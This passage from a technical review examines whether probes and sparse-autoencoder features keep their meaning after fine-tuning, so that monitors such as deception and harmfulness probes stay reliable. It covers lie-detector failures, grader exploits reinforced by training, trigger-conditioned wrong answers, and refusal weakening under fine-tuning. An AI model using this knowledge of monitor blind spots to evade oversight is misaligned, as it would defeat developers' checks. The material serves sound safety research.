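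For features used in the reward, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares frozen probes with probes that developers keep updating or retrain from scratch as the model changes. Updating a probe lets it follow drift, but it can't learn a distinction that the labelled examples lack.

Training can also make rare disagreements common. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at a task exploit a mistake by the grader. Among 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one exploits the mistake is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. If one does, training reinforces it. The share of such cases in an old test set would then poorly predict their share in the trained model's output.

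Developers can also use labelled features to choose training data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) finds the concepts that best distinguish preferred from rejected responses and treats them as hypotheses about what the model will learn. This doesn't train the model directly against a probe. But it starts from concepts the model already has, so the labels may fit the model better at the start of a training run than at the end.

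### Do retrained probes show that the meaning survived?

In Duan's study, probes trained on the updated activations regained almost all of the lost AUC, but Duan does not claim that the concepts therefore kept their meaning. Duan interprets the damage as drift, but describes the study as "behavioral, not mechanistic" and does not explain which internal directions moved.

Duan measured recovery using the original labels and test cases from the original datasets. If the old and new meanings agree on all of those cases, a probe that reads the new meaning will score as well as one that reads the old. High recovery therefore can't rule out reanalysis.

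Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates the problem with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, either 0 or 1. The model is supposed to report it truthfully to an ally and give a rival the opposite answer. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be reading either. With rivals they are always opposite, so for any one probe

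$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{truth}} + \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1.$$

In one experiment, Jayabahu kept the weights of Llama 3.1 8B fixed and varied the instructions about rivals. Under one set of instructions, a newly trained probe and a probe frozen from a reference prompt both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the rival trials, the new probe's AUC for the true bit was 0.080, while the frozen probe's was 0.986. Retraining a probe can therefore change what it measures even when it passes the usual validation.

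Freezing a probe is not always safer than retraining it. When Jayabahu tested frozen probes on a version of the task in which the model had to work out the bit, their AUC fell as low as 0.282, while newly trained probes reached 1.000. The frozen probes had been trained on both ally and rival trials, so training on both was not enough to make them transfer. The game is artificial, with one-character answers. In its main version the prompt states the bit, so a successful probe may only be reading a stored copy of it.

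Published lie detectors have a similar weakness in more natural text. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on models that answered factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as characters who would deny the facts, such as a flat-earther. The paper defined a lie as a statement that contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say. For Llama 3.3 70B, most of the existing probes separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94. But all the true answers came with the assistant's prompt and all the false ones with a character's prompt, so a probe could separate them by detecting which prompt was used.

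The researchers then placed both kinds of answer after the same character's prompt. One probe's AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.328, and another's from 0.862 to 0.438. In another test, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false answer followed it. All but one of the existing probes scored below chance, which suggests they had partly learned to detect compliance. For the invented "deception" alarm, this means a probe could look accurate on both fictional lies and the assistant's lies without detecting what they have in common.

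Other evidence supports the objection. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic mistakes when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". They trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's, scoring only questions where the two disagree. Probes on the middle layers usually still indicated the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts.

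This is the right kind of test, and it suggests that a model can learn to give wrong answers without losing its earlier concept of truth, which is closer to coexistence than to reanalysis. However, the models needed both answers, because the name in the prompt was the cue for which one to give. A grader that is wrong in 1% of cases provides no such cue, and training on its scores puts less pressure on a model to represent truth separately from what the grader accepts.

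### What researchers have observed in trained models

There is good evidence that training changes which inputs activate existing parts of a model. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used one dictionary to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In each version, they picked the 64 latents that responded most strongly to harmful requests relative to harmless ones, and only five were in both groups. They then combined the chat model's 64 latents into a direction and removed it from the activations. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%, so the direction affects refusal. A label written for one of these latents in the base model might not have mentioned harmful requests. The study doesn't establish whether the latents also kept their earlier examples, as reanalysis would require.

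*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies prompts that hint at a wrong answer, for instance by saying "I think the answer is B." It traces the resulting errors to a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In three models, resetting eight of these heads reversed 69–92% of the errors, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. The heads already existed in the pretrained models. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, was enough to make it follow hints in chat format. A developer who tested only what those examples taught would have had no reason to look for this change.

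*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) reports that a security model kept a circuit from its base model, but some cues reversed their effect with no loss of accuracy on held-out examples.

None of these studies follows a labelled monitor through further training and shows that its concept split, merged or came to depend on something else while the owner's tests still passed. Galichin and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues make the weaker finding that there are new conditions of use. Fetterman's result is the closest to a silent reanalysis, but it concerns how cues affect the model's own classifications rather than a monitor's readings. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because studies that score probes on the original labels and test cases could easily miss them.

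## Do a base model's features keep their meaning after fine-tuning?

A probe reads one property, whereas a sparse autoencoder gives readings for thousands of latents at once. For a broader view of what fine-tuning has changed, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder on the base model, freeze it, and run it on the fine-tuned model's activations. Because the autoencoder stays the same, any difference in the latents must come from the model or its input. Establishing whether a particular latent's label is still accurate is harder.

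### Reading a new model with an old dictionary

Researchers usually begin by checking how well the old dictionary reconstructs the new activations. A common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 0. A score of 1 is no better than giving the average activation every time, and a dictionary that fits badly can score above 1.

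Researchers can also run the same text through both models and compare the latents. If $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ are the sets of latents active on a token, their overlap is

$$\frac{|A_{\text{old}} \cap A_{\text{new}}|}{|A_{\text{old}} \cup A_{\text{new}}|}.$$

The cosine similarity between the two full lists of latent values also depends on how strongly each latent is active. Finally, researchers can collect the texts on which a latent is active in the new model and check whether its old description still fits them.

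Only this last check tests a label directly, and studies often skip it. For example, *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same dictionary before and after fine-tuning. It relies on earlier work for the claim that a latent usually continues to represent similar concepts, and does not test that claim.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that a feature has kept its meaning. In the invented example, a "false statement" feature comes to fire on whatever a grader would mark wrong. Its direction stays the same, so the old dictionary would reconstruct the activations as well as before.

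Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, give a more general argument, using a simplified linear autoencoder. Suppose that the columns of $W$ are the dictionary's directions, at right angles to one another, so that the reconstruction of $x$ is $WW^{T}x$. If we rotate the directions among themselves with a matrix $Q$, the reconstruction is the same, because

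$$(WQ)(WQ)^{T} = WQQ^{T}W^{T} = WW^{T}.$$

But the latents change from $z$ to $Q^{T}z$, so information that one latent carried alone may now be spread over many. A probe that reads all the latents can still recover it, but a person watching only the labelled latent can't.

Gupte and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia-160M, a small language model. They trained one copy for five generations, each time on text the previous generation had written, and another on the same amount of human-written text. The frozen dictionary's reconstructions got steadily worse in the first copy relative to the second. Training the dictionary further on each generation restored most of the reconstruction quality. Probes that used all the latents also recovered, but probes limited to the best one, two or five did not. In the larger Gemma 2 2B, the results for individual latents varied by layer.

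### Base dictionaries on chat models

Researchers first compared base and chat models this way in 2024. Dictionaries trained on a middle layer of the base versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 0.5B reconstructed the chat versions' activations almost as well as dictionaries trained on the chat versions. The comparison excluded tokens with unusually large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total. The base model's dictionary failed to reconstruct chat activations well for Gemma 1 2B, whose base and chat weights differed far more than usual.

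Galichin and colleagues extended the comparison to six pairs of models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three layers each. Their dictionaries had 65,536 latents, of which 100 could be active at once. Switching from pretraining text to chat conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. The base dictionaries did about 9% worse than dictionaries trained on the chat models. Much of the loss therefore came from the change of text rather than from fine-tuning. The Qwen2.5 models showed hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in their pretraining data.

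Base dictionaries might transfer well just because fine-tuning barely changes the activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran identical text through both models of each pair and selected the tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13–17% of all tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, the overlap between active latents was only 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, the two models shared roughly 18 to 67 of them.

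Galichin and colleagues conclude that the main effect of fine-tuning is to change when existing features are active. They call this "feature drift", which is different from the representational drift discussed earlier.

The low overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. The dictionary's squared error on the chat activations was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. The dictionary therefore captured something specific to the chat model, but its errors were large relative to the change it had to describe. Galichin and colleagues report the overlap only for tokens whose activations differed a lot between the two models, so we can't compare it with the normal turnover on tokens whose activations barely differed.

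In their study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B, only five latents were among the 64 most responsive to harmful requests in both the base and the chat model. The researchers combined each model's 64 latents to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible. The latents chosen from the chat model reached a cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.34 for those from the base model.

Galichin and colleagues then added or removed each combined direction while the chat model was answering. The direction built from the chat model's latents had strong effects whether added or removed, and adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. The direction built from the base model's latents had much weaker effects and produced refusals less than 5% of the time. The prompt format may explain part of the difference between the two lists, because they read the chat model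 at the last token of its chat template and the base model at a line break after the instruction.

This is the best candidate for reanalysis among the frozen-dictionary results, but it could also be a different change. Suppose one of the 64 latents was labeled "legal text" and was active on 500 passages in the base model. In the chat model, it might be active on 450 of those passages and 450 harmful requests, so the label would describe half of the inputs that activate it. Or it might be active on only 50 of the old passages and 450 harmful requests, so the label would describe a tenth. In either case, the latent could appear on the chat model's list but not on the base model's. Reanalysis requires a latent to keep most of its old examples, which happens only in the first case. Even then, a researcher would have to show that one new property explains both groups.

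### Why small movements can look large

Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared the activations and latents before and after. The starting model had already had instruction training, so the results show the effects of further fine-tuning, not of turning a base model into a chat model. The differences were greatest at layer 22, the latest of the three layers tested:

| Training task | Training examples | Similarity of activations | Similarity of latents |
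|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Maths word problems | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a substantial change in meaning. However, the activations are less stable than a cosine similarity of 0.96 suggests. If two activations of equal length have that similarity, the difference between them is 28% as long as either one.

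Activations can also share a large component across all tokens, which raises their similarity. Suppose this shared component is 4.9 times as long as the rest of the activation and at right angles to it. If fine-tuning replaced the rest with something unrelated of the same length, the cosine between the old and new activations would still be $4.9^2/(4.9^2 + 1) = 0.96$. The dictionary subtracts a fixed offset before computing its latents, which can remove much of the shared component.

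Thresholds can have the opposite effect, making a small change look large. In an example with 20 latents and a threshold of 1, ten latents have a value of 1.05 and are active, while the other ten have a value of 0.95 and are set to zero. Fine-tuning then lowers five of the active ones by 0.1 and raises five of the inactive ones by 0.1. Before the threshold is applied, the old and new values have a cosine of 0.998. Afterwards, the cosine is 0.50 and the overlap is 0.33, because fine-tuning replaced half of the active latents.

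Dictionaries that keep only the 100 largest values, like those of Galichin and colleagues, have the same problem. A latent that rises from 101st place to 100th becomes active and makes another inactive. Not all real latents are this close to a threshold, but the example shows that low latent similarity doesn't by itself mean any concept has changed.

The size of the movement can't explain all of Chopra's results, though. Training on refusals and training on tool calls left the activations about equally similar to the base model's (0.980 and 0.976), but the latents were much less similar after the first than after the second (0.707 and 0.873). Chopra tested each model on text from its own task, so either the training or the test text could account for the difference in latent similarity.

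Chopra also looked for the latents that fine-tuning disturbed most, by nudging the original activations along the main directions of change and recording which latents switched on or off. At layer 22, latents described as "code" made up 25% of those recorded for maths training and 40% for logical inference, although neither task involves programming. Chopra suggests that fine-tuning repurposes code features as general scaffolding.

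These percentages are five latents out of 20 and four out of ten, because the analysis kept ten latents for each direction it selected. The same rule weakens Chopra's finding that safety training mostly affects early layers. That finding rests on 30 latents at layer 7 against 10 at layer 22, which only means that the analysis selected three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The descriptions also date from before the fine-tuning. If the "code" latents now respond to steps in arithmetic, that could be reanalysis, but someone would have to read their new firing sets to find out.

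### When the dictionary itself stops working

A dictionary can also fit the new activations so badly that we can learn little from its latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space, to classify photographs. They read the fine-tuned model's image activations with a dictionary trained on the original model. The dictionary had 2,048 latents, with 16 active at a time.

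| Fine-tuning method | Unexplained variance | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Standard | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Standard, then averaging the weights with the original model's | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| With a penalty for moving the activations | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| With a penalty for activating new latents | 0.25 | 0.78 |

Morelli and colleagues say that standard fine-tuning erases about 80% of the model's semantic concepts, but their dictionary's latents can't show which concepts survived. The dictionary's unexplained variance was 1.28, which means it did worse than a constant guess. A large enough rotation of the activations would produce the same result even if every concept kept its meaning.

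Much of the movement in the activations was also unnecessary for the task. The model trained with a penalty for moving them classified 82.8% of the ImageNet test photographs correctly, compared with a published 81.3% for standard fine-tuning.

This penalised model is more informative about the latents because the old dictionary still reconstructed its activations well. An overlap of 0.67 means roughly 13 of the 16 active latents stayed the same for a typical image. The other three may reflect a real change in what the model detects, or values close to the cut-off.

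### Truth, refusal and harmfulness

Comparing single directions avoids some of these problems because it requires no dictionary. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning or all of post-training. They found a "truthfulness" direction in each model by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones.

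In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions were very similar across the three versions. A probe built from the base model classified statements in the later versions about as accurately as their own probes did, with differences of at most 3.8 percentage points across six datasets. Adding or subtracting the base direction to steer the later models also changed their true-or-false answers almost as much as using their own directions did.

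This is good evidence against differentiation of truth on these simple statements, because both the reading and the effect carried over. It is weaker evidence about reanalysis, because the statements were unambiguous facts, such as which country a city is in, and a feature for "what a grader would accept" would give the same answers as a feature for truth.

Refusal gave a different result. The base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with the later versions' directions. Du, Li and colleagues added each direction to the activations for 100 harmless requests and counted the replies that began with a refusal phrase:

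| Model receiving the direction | Its own direction | The base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59% | 59% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 100% | 85% |
| All of post-training | 100% | 8% |

They conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction transfers poorly. The 85% shows that it transferred better to the model with only supervised fine-tuning, although removing it from that model did not reduce refusals of harmful requests.

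It is also unclear whether the base model's direction ever represented refusal. The researchers derived it by contrasting harmful and harmless requests, and the base model refused only 21% of the harmful ones. The direction may have mostly represented the content of the request, in which case the low similarity is between two different concepts.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested harmfulness and refusal at separate places in the prompt. They trained probes on eight chat models to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the probes unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuning data were ordinary instructions, code, maths problems and medical questions, but 84 versions became at least 10 percentage points more likely to comply with harmful requests.

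One probe read the last token of the user's request, and another read the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins. Cao and colleagues measured the distance between the scores for harmful and harmless requests, relative to the spread of those scores, and divided it by the same quantity in the original model. A value of 1 means the separation is unchanged. The table gives medians.

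| What the probe reads | Refusal weakened (84 models) | Refusal kept (54 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, end of request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Harmfulness, end of template | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, end of template, new probe | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Length of request, end of template | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The probe worked as well as before at the end of the request, even in a model that complied with 92% of harmful requests. It did worse at the end of the template, where it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models whose refusals had weakened. The new probe recovered part of the loss, so some of the loss was drift. The length probe also got worse at this position, which shows that fine-tuning disturbs it in general, but that decline followed the weakening of refusals much less closely than the original probe's did.

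The original models already treated the two positions differently. On harmless requests written to look harmful, the end-of-template probe raised false alarms in 47–83% of cases, while the end-of-request probe did so in 1–6%. Cao and colleagues infer that the end-of-template reading resembles the model's inclination to refuse. If so, the label "harmful request" was inaccurate for that probe from the start, and fine-tuning separated two things that had usually occurred together. A person who gave both probes that label might mistake this for differentiation, in which one concept splits in two.

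The stability at the end of the request also has limits. The harmful and harmless requests came from different sources, which made them easier to tell apart. On requests from sources the probes weren't trained on, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the original separation. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the models use either reading to decide whether to refuse.

### Does fine-tuning reuse old features or create new ones?

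Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly recombines concepts the base model already has. Zhang and colleagues' results support this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 817 worked maths problems, and just 100 latents accounted for 25% of the total change. They then put worked solutions in the original model's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. Of the 100 latents this changed most, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. If a prompt alone can produce much of the same change, the fine-tuned model is probably relying on features the base model already had.

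Reinforcement learning may work similarly. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a single dictionary on activations from Qwen2.5 1.5B before and during reinforcement learning on maths, so a feature that appeared only during training could have received its own latent. Instead, most of the change was in about ten latents, and those that became more active mainly marked arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps.

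Adding the directions of these latents to the original model raised its share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5% to 19%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy changed much less when the graders ignored formatting, so most of the early gain came from better formatting. After 2,000 further training steps, accuracy ignoring formatting rose from 30% to 41%.

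Du, Tang and colleagues measured change by each latent's average activation. This can miss reanalysis, because the average may hardly change when a feature comes to depend on a different property.

Other studies report new features. In *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, Horn and Elliott (2025) fine-tuned one-layer models and tracked which features emerged, disappeared or persisted. Crosscoder studies also describe concepts specific to chat models. Du, Li and colleagues copied activations for factual statements between base and post-trained models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained one, but copying in the other direction often failed. The researchers infer that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and adds new ones, so that the two coexist.

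A frozen base dictionary can't settle the dispute, because it has no latent for a concept that the base model lacked. It must approximate the new concept with old latents or leave it in the reconstruction error, where a rare concept may go unnoticed. If a new feature were active on one token in a thousand and accounted for half the variance on those tokens, omitting it would raise the fraction of variance left unexplained by about 0.0005. In the refusal study, the best combination of 64 latents still left 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. The rest could lie along other old latents or along directions that fine-tuning created.

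For someone who relies on labels, reused features are more worrying than new ones. Adding features alone leaves the old labels correct, but if fine-tuning makes old features activate under new conditions, their labels can become wrong even while the dictionary still reconstructs the activations well.

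## What can a dictionary shared by two checkpoints show, and what does it hide?

Training a second dictionary on the new checkpoint would supply the latents that a frozen one lacks, but researchers would then have to guess which latents in the two dictionaries correspond. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which avoids this guessing by training one dictionary on both models at once, so that a latent and its label apply to both. But the design assumes that each latent is active on the same texts in both models, and some changes of meaning make that assumption false.

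### How a crosscoder works

Researchers run the same text through both checkpoints and save the activations at one layer. Each token then has an old activation $x_{\text{old}}$ and a new one $x_{\text{new}}$. The encoder reads both and computes a single value for each latent $j$:

$$z_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{old}}\cdot x_{\text{old}} + e_j^{\text{new}}\cdot x_{\text{new}} + b_j\big).$$

Each latent has two decoder directions, one per checkpoint, and the same values produce both reconstructions:

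$$\hat{x}_{\text{old}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{old}} + b^{\text{old}}, \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{new}} + b^{\text{new}}.$$

In the earlier example of drift, a quarter turn moved the activation $(3, 1)$ to $(-1, 3)$ and a feature's direction from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. A crosscoder latent can have $(1, 0)$ as its old direction and $(0, 1)$ as its new one. If its encoder vectors are half as long as these directions, its value is $1.5 + 1.5 = 3$, which is correct for both checkpoints. A frozen dictionary would give $-1$ after the turn.

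Training minimises

$$\lVert x_{\text{old}} - \hat{x}_{\text{old}} \rVert^2 + \lVert x_{\text{new}} - \hat{x}_{\text{new}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \big(\lVert d_j^{\text{old}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{new}} \rVert\big).$$

The last term is an L1 penalty on active latents, and it adds the lengths of the two directions separately. If a latent's new direction has length 1 and its old direction has length 0.1, shrinking the old direction to zero reduces the summed length from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead used the joint length of the two directions, treated as one long vector, the same change would reduce it only from 1.005 to 1. Adding the lengths therefore pushes training to remove weak directions completely, which produces latents that belong to one model only. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports that penalizing the joint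 length does not produce such latents.

### Comparing a latent's two directions

Two measurements sort the latents after training. The relative norm compares the lengths of the two directions,

$$r_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{new}} \rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\text{old}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{new}} \rVert},$$

and the cosine between them shows whether they point the same way.

| Relative norm | Cosine | Usual interpretation |
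|---|---|---|
| Near 0.5 | Near 1 | Shared |
| Near 0.5 | Low or negative | Shared, but used differently |
| Near 0 | Not informative | Exclusive to the old model |
| Near 1 | Not informative | Exclusive to the new model |

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small base model, similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. The distribution of cosine similarities for the shared latents peaked near 1 but extended to negative values. Latents with low similarity often responded to a single token in specific contexts.

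A low cosine is weak evidence that a model uses a concept differently. The latent in the quarter-turn example has a cosine of 0, although its meaning has not changed. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues produced low cosines in synthetic data by rotating the shared features. One way to tell a rotation from a change in use is to compare a latent's angles to its neighbours within each checkpoint, because rotating the whole space leaves those angles unchanged.

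The cosine also depends on how researchers train the crosscoder. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained two crosscoders with different sparsity methods on the same pair of Gemma models. The share of shared latents with a cosine above 0.9 was 90% in one crosscoder and 61% in the other.

Neither the relative norm nor the cosine measures a feature's effects. This kind of crosscoder uses activations from only one layer, so both measurements stay the same if later layers begin to respond differently to the same direction.

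A crosscoder can in principle represent a concept that splits or merges. Suppose the old model has one "deception" direction, and the new model has separate directions for lies in fiction and lies by the assistant. The crosscoder could represent this with two shared latents that have the same old direction and different new ones. A merger would be the reverse, with two old directions and one new one. This is an inference from the architecture, not an experimental result. But because the encoder also takes the new checkpoint's activations as input, the two "deception" latents would be active on different texts even if the old model never distinguished between the two kinds of lie. Anyone who looked only at the relative norms would then wrongly conclude that the old model already had both concepts.

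### When a concept fires on different texts

Changes in the firing set are harder to represent. On any text, latent $j$ adds $z_j d_j^{\text{old}}$ to one reconstruction and $z_j d_j^{\text{new}}$ to the other, so if both directions are nonzero, it contributes to both reconstructions or to neither. A shared latent's firing set is therefore identical in the two checkpoints, however the models differ. Reading its top examples can't reveal a change, because there is only one list for both checkpoints.

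For example, suppose that a concept fires on texts of types A and B before further training, and on types A and C afterwards. It has the same direction of length 1 in both checkpoints and a value of 1 whenever it fires. With 100 texts of each type, the crosscoder could represent it in several ways:

| Latents | Number of latents | Total penalty, before multiplying by λ | Times a latent is active | Squared error |
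|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared on A, old-only on B, new-only on C | 3 | 400 | 300 | 0 |
| Old-only on A and B, new-only on A and C | 2 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| One shared latent on A, B and C | 1 | 400 | 300 | 133 |
| One shared latent on A | 1 | 200 | 100 | 200 |

In the third row, the best length for each direction is 2/3, because the concept is present in each model on two-thirds of the texts.

Minder and colleagues describe the first two solutions in an appendix and show that the L1 penalty does not distinguish between them. A limit on the number of active latents favours the three-latent solution if the dictionary is large enough to include it. Minder and colleagues use this case to explain why crosscoders wrongly classify concepts as new.

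The effect on the label is a further inference. Someone who had labelled the concept from examples of types A and B would look for it after training and find the shared latent. That latent's examples are all of type A, so the old label would still seem to fit. The lost examples are under a second latent and the gained examples under a third, and the relative norms do not connect either one to the shared latent. The only sign of a connection is that all three directions are parallel.

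Reanalysis is even easier to miss. In the earlier table of 1,000 statements, the old "false statement" feature and its successor both fired on 190 statements, and each also fired on 10 that the other did not. A single shared latent active on the 190 would leave 5% of the feature's squared length unexplained. Representing the rest would take two more latents, each active on 1% of the statements. If the crosscoder used those latents for something more common, the whole change would go into the reconstruction error, and the "false statement" concept would look unchanged.

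An experiment with synthetic data supports part of this argument. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had noticed that their comparisons of real models always produced nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models, often with similar content. They generated artificial activations from a common pool of features and varied how often each feature was active in both models at once. When a feature was rarely active in both at once, the crosscoder represented it as exclusive latents, symmetrically across the two models. They suggest that fine-tuning could have this effect on a refusal feature by making it depend on both the user's request and the assistant's reply.

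This confirms the argument for cases where the two firing sets barely overlap. The synthetic data did not isolate the case that matters most for labels, where a concept keeps most of its examples. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also describe their results as preliminary, and say only that differences in co-activation or context plausibly explain at least part of the symmetry.

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a post about Minder and colleagues' research, likewise says that a crosscoder will learn chat-specific latents for old concepts that the chat model reuses in new contexts. It also lists a variant, the tied crosscoder, which removes the constraint that causes the blind spot by letting a latent have a different strength in each model.

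### Most "chat-only" latents in Gemma were not new

Minder and colleagues tested how often latents that seem exclusive to one model in a crosscoder really are. They trained crosscoders with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using web text and conversations. They counted a latent as chat-only if its base direction was at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

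One crosscoder used the L1 penalty. The other used BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $100n$ largest values of $z_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert)$ and sets the rest to zero. Both crosscoders had about 100 latents active per token, but they gave very different results:

| | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
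| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Two faults of the L1 penalty inflate the number of chat-only latents. Minder and colleagues call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has length 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the latent's value is 1. For a true length $c$, training minimises $(c - b)^2 + \lambda b$ over the decoder length $b$, which gives $b = c - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the chat direction shrinks to length 0.7 and the base direction disappears. The latent then looks chat-only, although the concept is present in both models.

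The other fault is latent decoupling, the two-latent solution in the table of A, B and C. The base model contains the concept, but a separate base-only latent reconstructs it.

To detect both faults, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It measures how much of a latent's chat direction is present in some target $y$, across all the tokens $i$ on which the latent is active:

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i z_j(i)\; d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot y_i}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 \sum_i z_j(i)^2}.$$

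They compute $\beta$ for each model and divide the base model's value by the chat model's. To check for shrinkage, they use each model's reconstruction error with latent $j$ left out as the target. In the example above, the base model still contains 0.3 of the concept and the chat model contains 1, so the error ratio is 0.3. To check for decoupling, they use each model's reconstruction as the target. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

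Most of the 3,176 latents from the L1 crosscoder failed this test, while most of BatchTopK's 134 passed. Minder and colleagues also compared the L1 group with an equal number of BatchTopK latents, the 3,176 with the highest relative norms. More of the BatchTopK latents passed, whatever thresholds they chose. The L1 crosscoder also overcounted chat-only latents in two Llama models.

The BatchTopK latents were also easier to interpret. One is active on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, but not on a remark expressing dislike of French people. Another responds to such remarks but not to such requests. A third is active when the user states something false. About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on the tokens that mark the turns of a conversation, which the base model was unlikely to have learned to represent in the same way.

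### What latent scaling leaves open

Latent scaling catches the two-latent solution but not the three-latent one. In the worked case, a new-only latent on A and C fails the test with a reconstruction ratio of 0.5, because the old model's reconstruction contains the direction on half of those texts. If the new-only latent is active on C alone, the ratio is 0 and the latent passes as specific to the new model, even though its direction is an old one that the model now uses on new texts. Minder and colleagues list as a significant limitation of their work that they can't distinguish a latent that chat training created from an existing one whose activation pattern has shifted.

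Minder and colleagues looked for parallel directions in the L1 crosscoder and found 109 pairs of a base-only latent and a chat-only latent whose directions had a cosine above 0.9. In 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, and in some pairs they almost never had high values together. Minder and colleagues conclude that the two models represent some concepts in the same way but use them in different places. These pairs are the study's closest thing to a direct observation of a changed firing set, but they are ambiguous because the L1 crosscoder divided shared concepts unnecessarily.

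In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent was found to be parallel to a shared or base-only one. The three-latent solution should have produced such pairs, so their absence is evidence that this solution is not common among the 134 chat-only latents. It is weaker evidence about rare changes, because the crosscoder may have had no latents to spare for them.

The latents missed much of the difference between the models. Minder and colleagues added the latents' chat directions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's. With BatchTopK, of the 3,176 latents, the half with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap on the first few tokens of a response, compared with 6% for the other half. In the L1 crosscoder, the relative norm did not identify which latents mattered.

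With either crosscoder, replacing all the latents closed 59% of the gap over whole responses, but using only what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. So a monitor's owner who finds no worrying exclusive latents has examined only part of what chat training changed.

### Shared concepts crowd out exclusive ones

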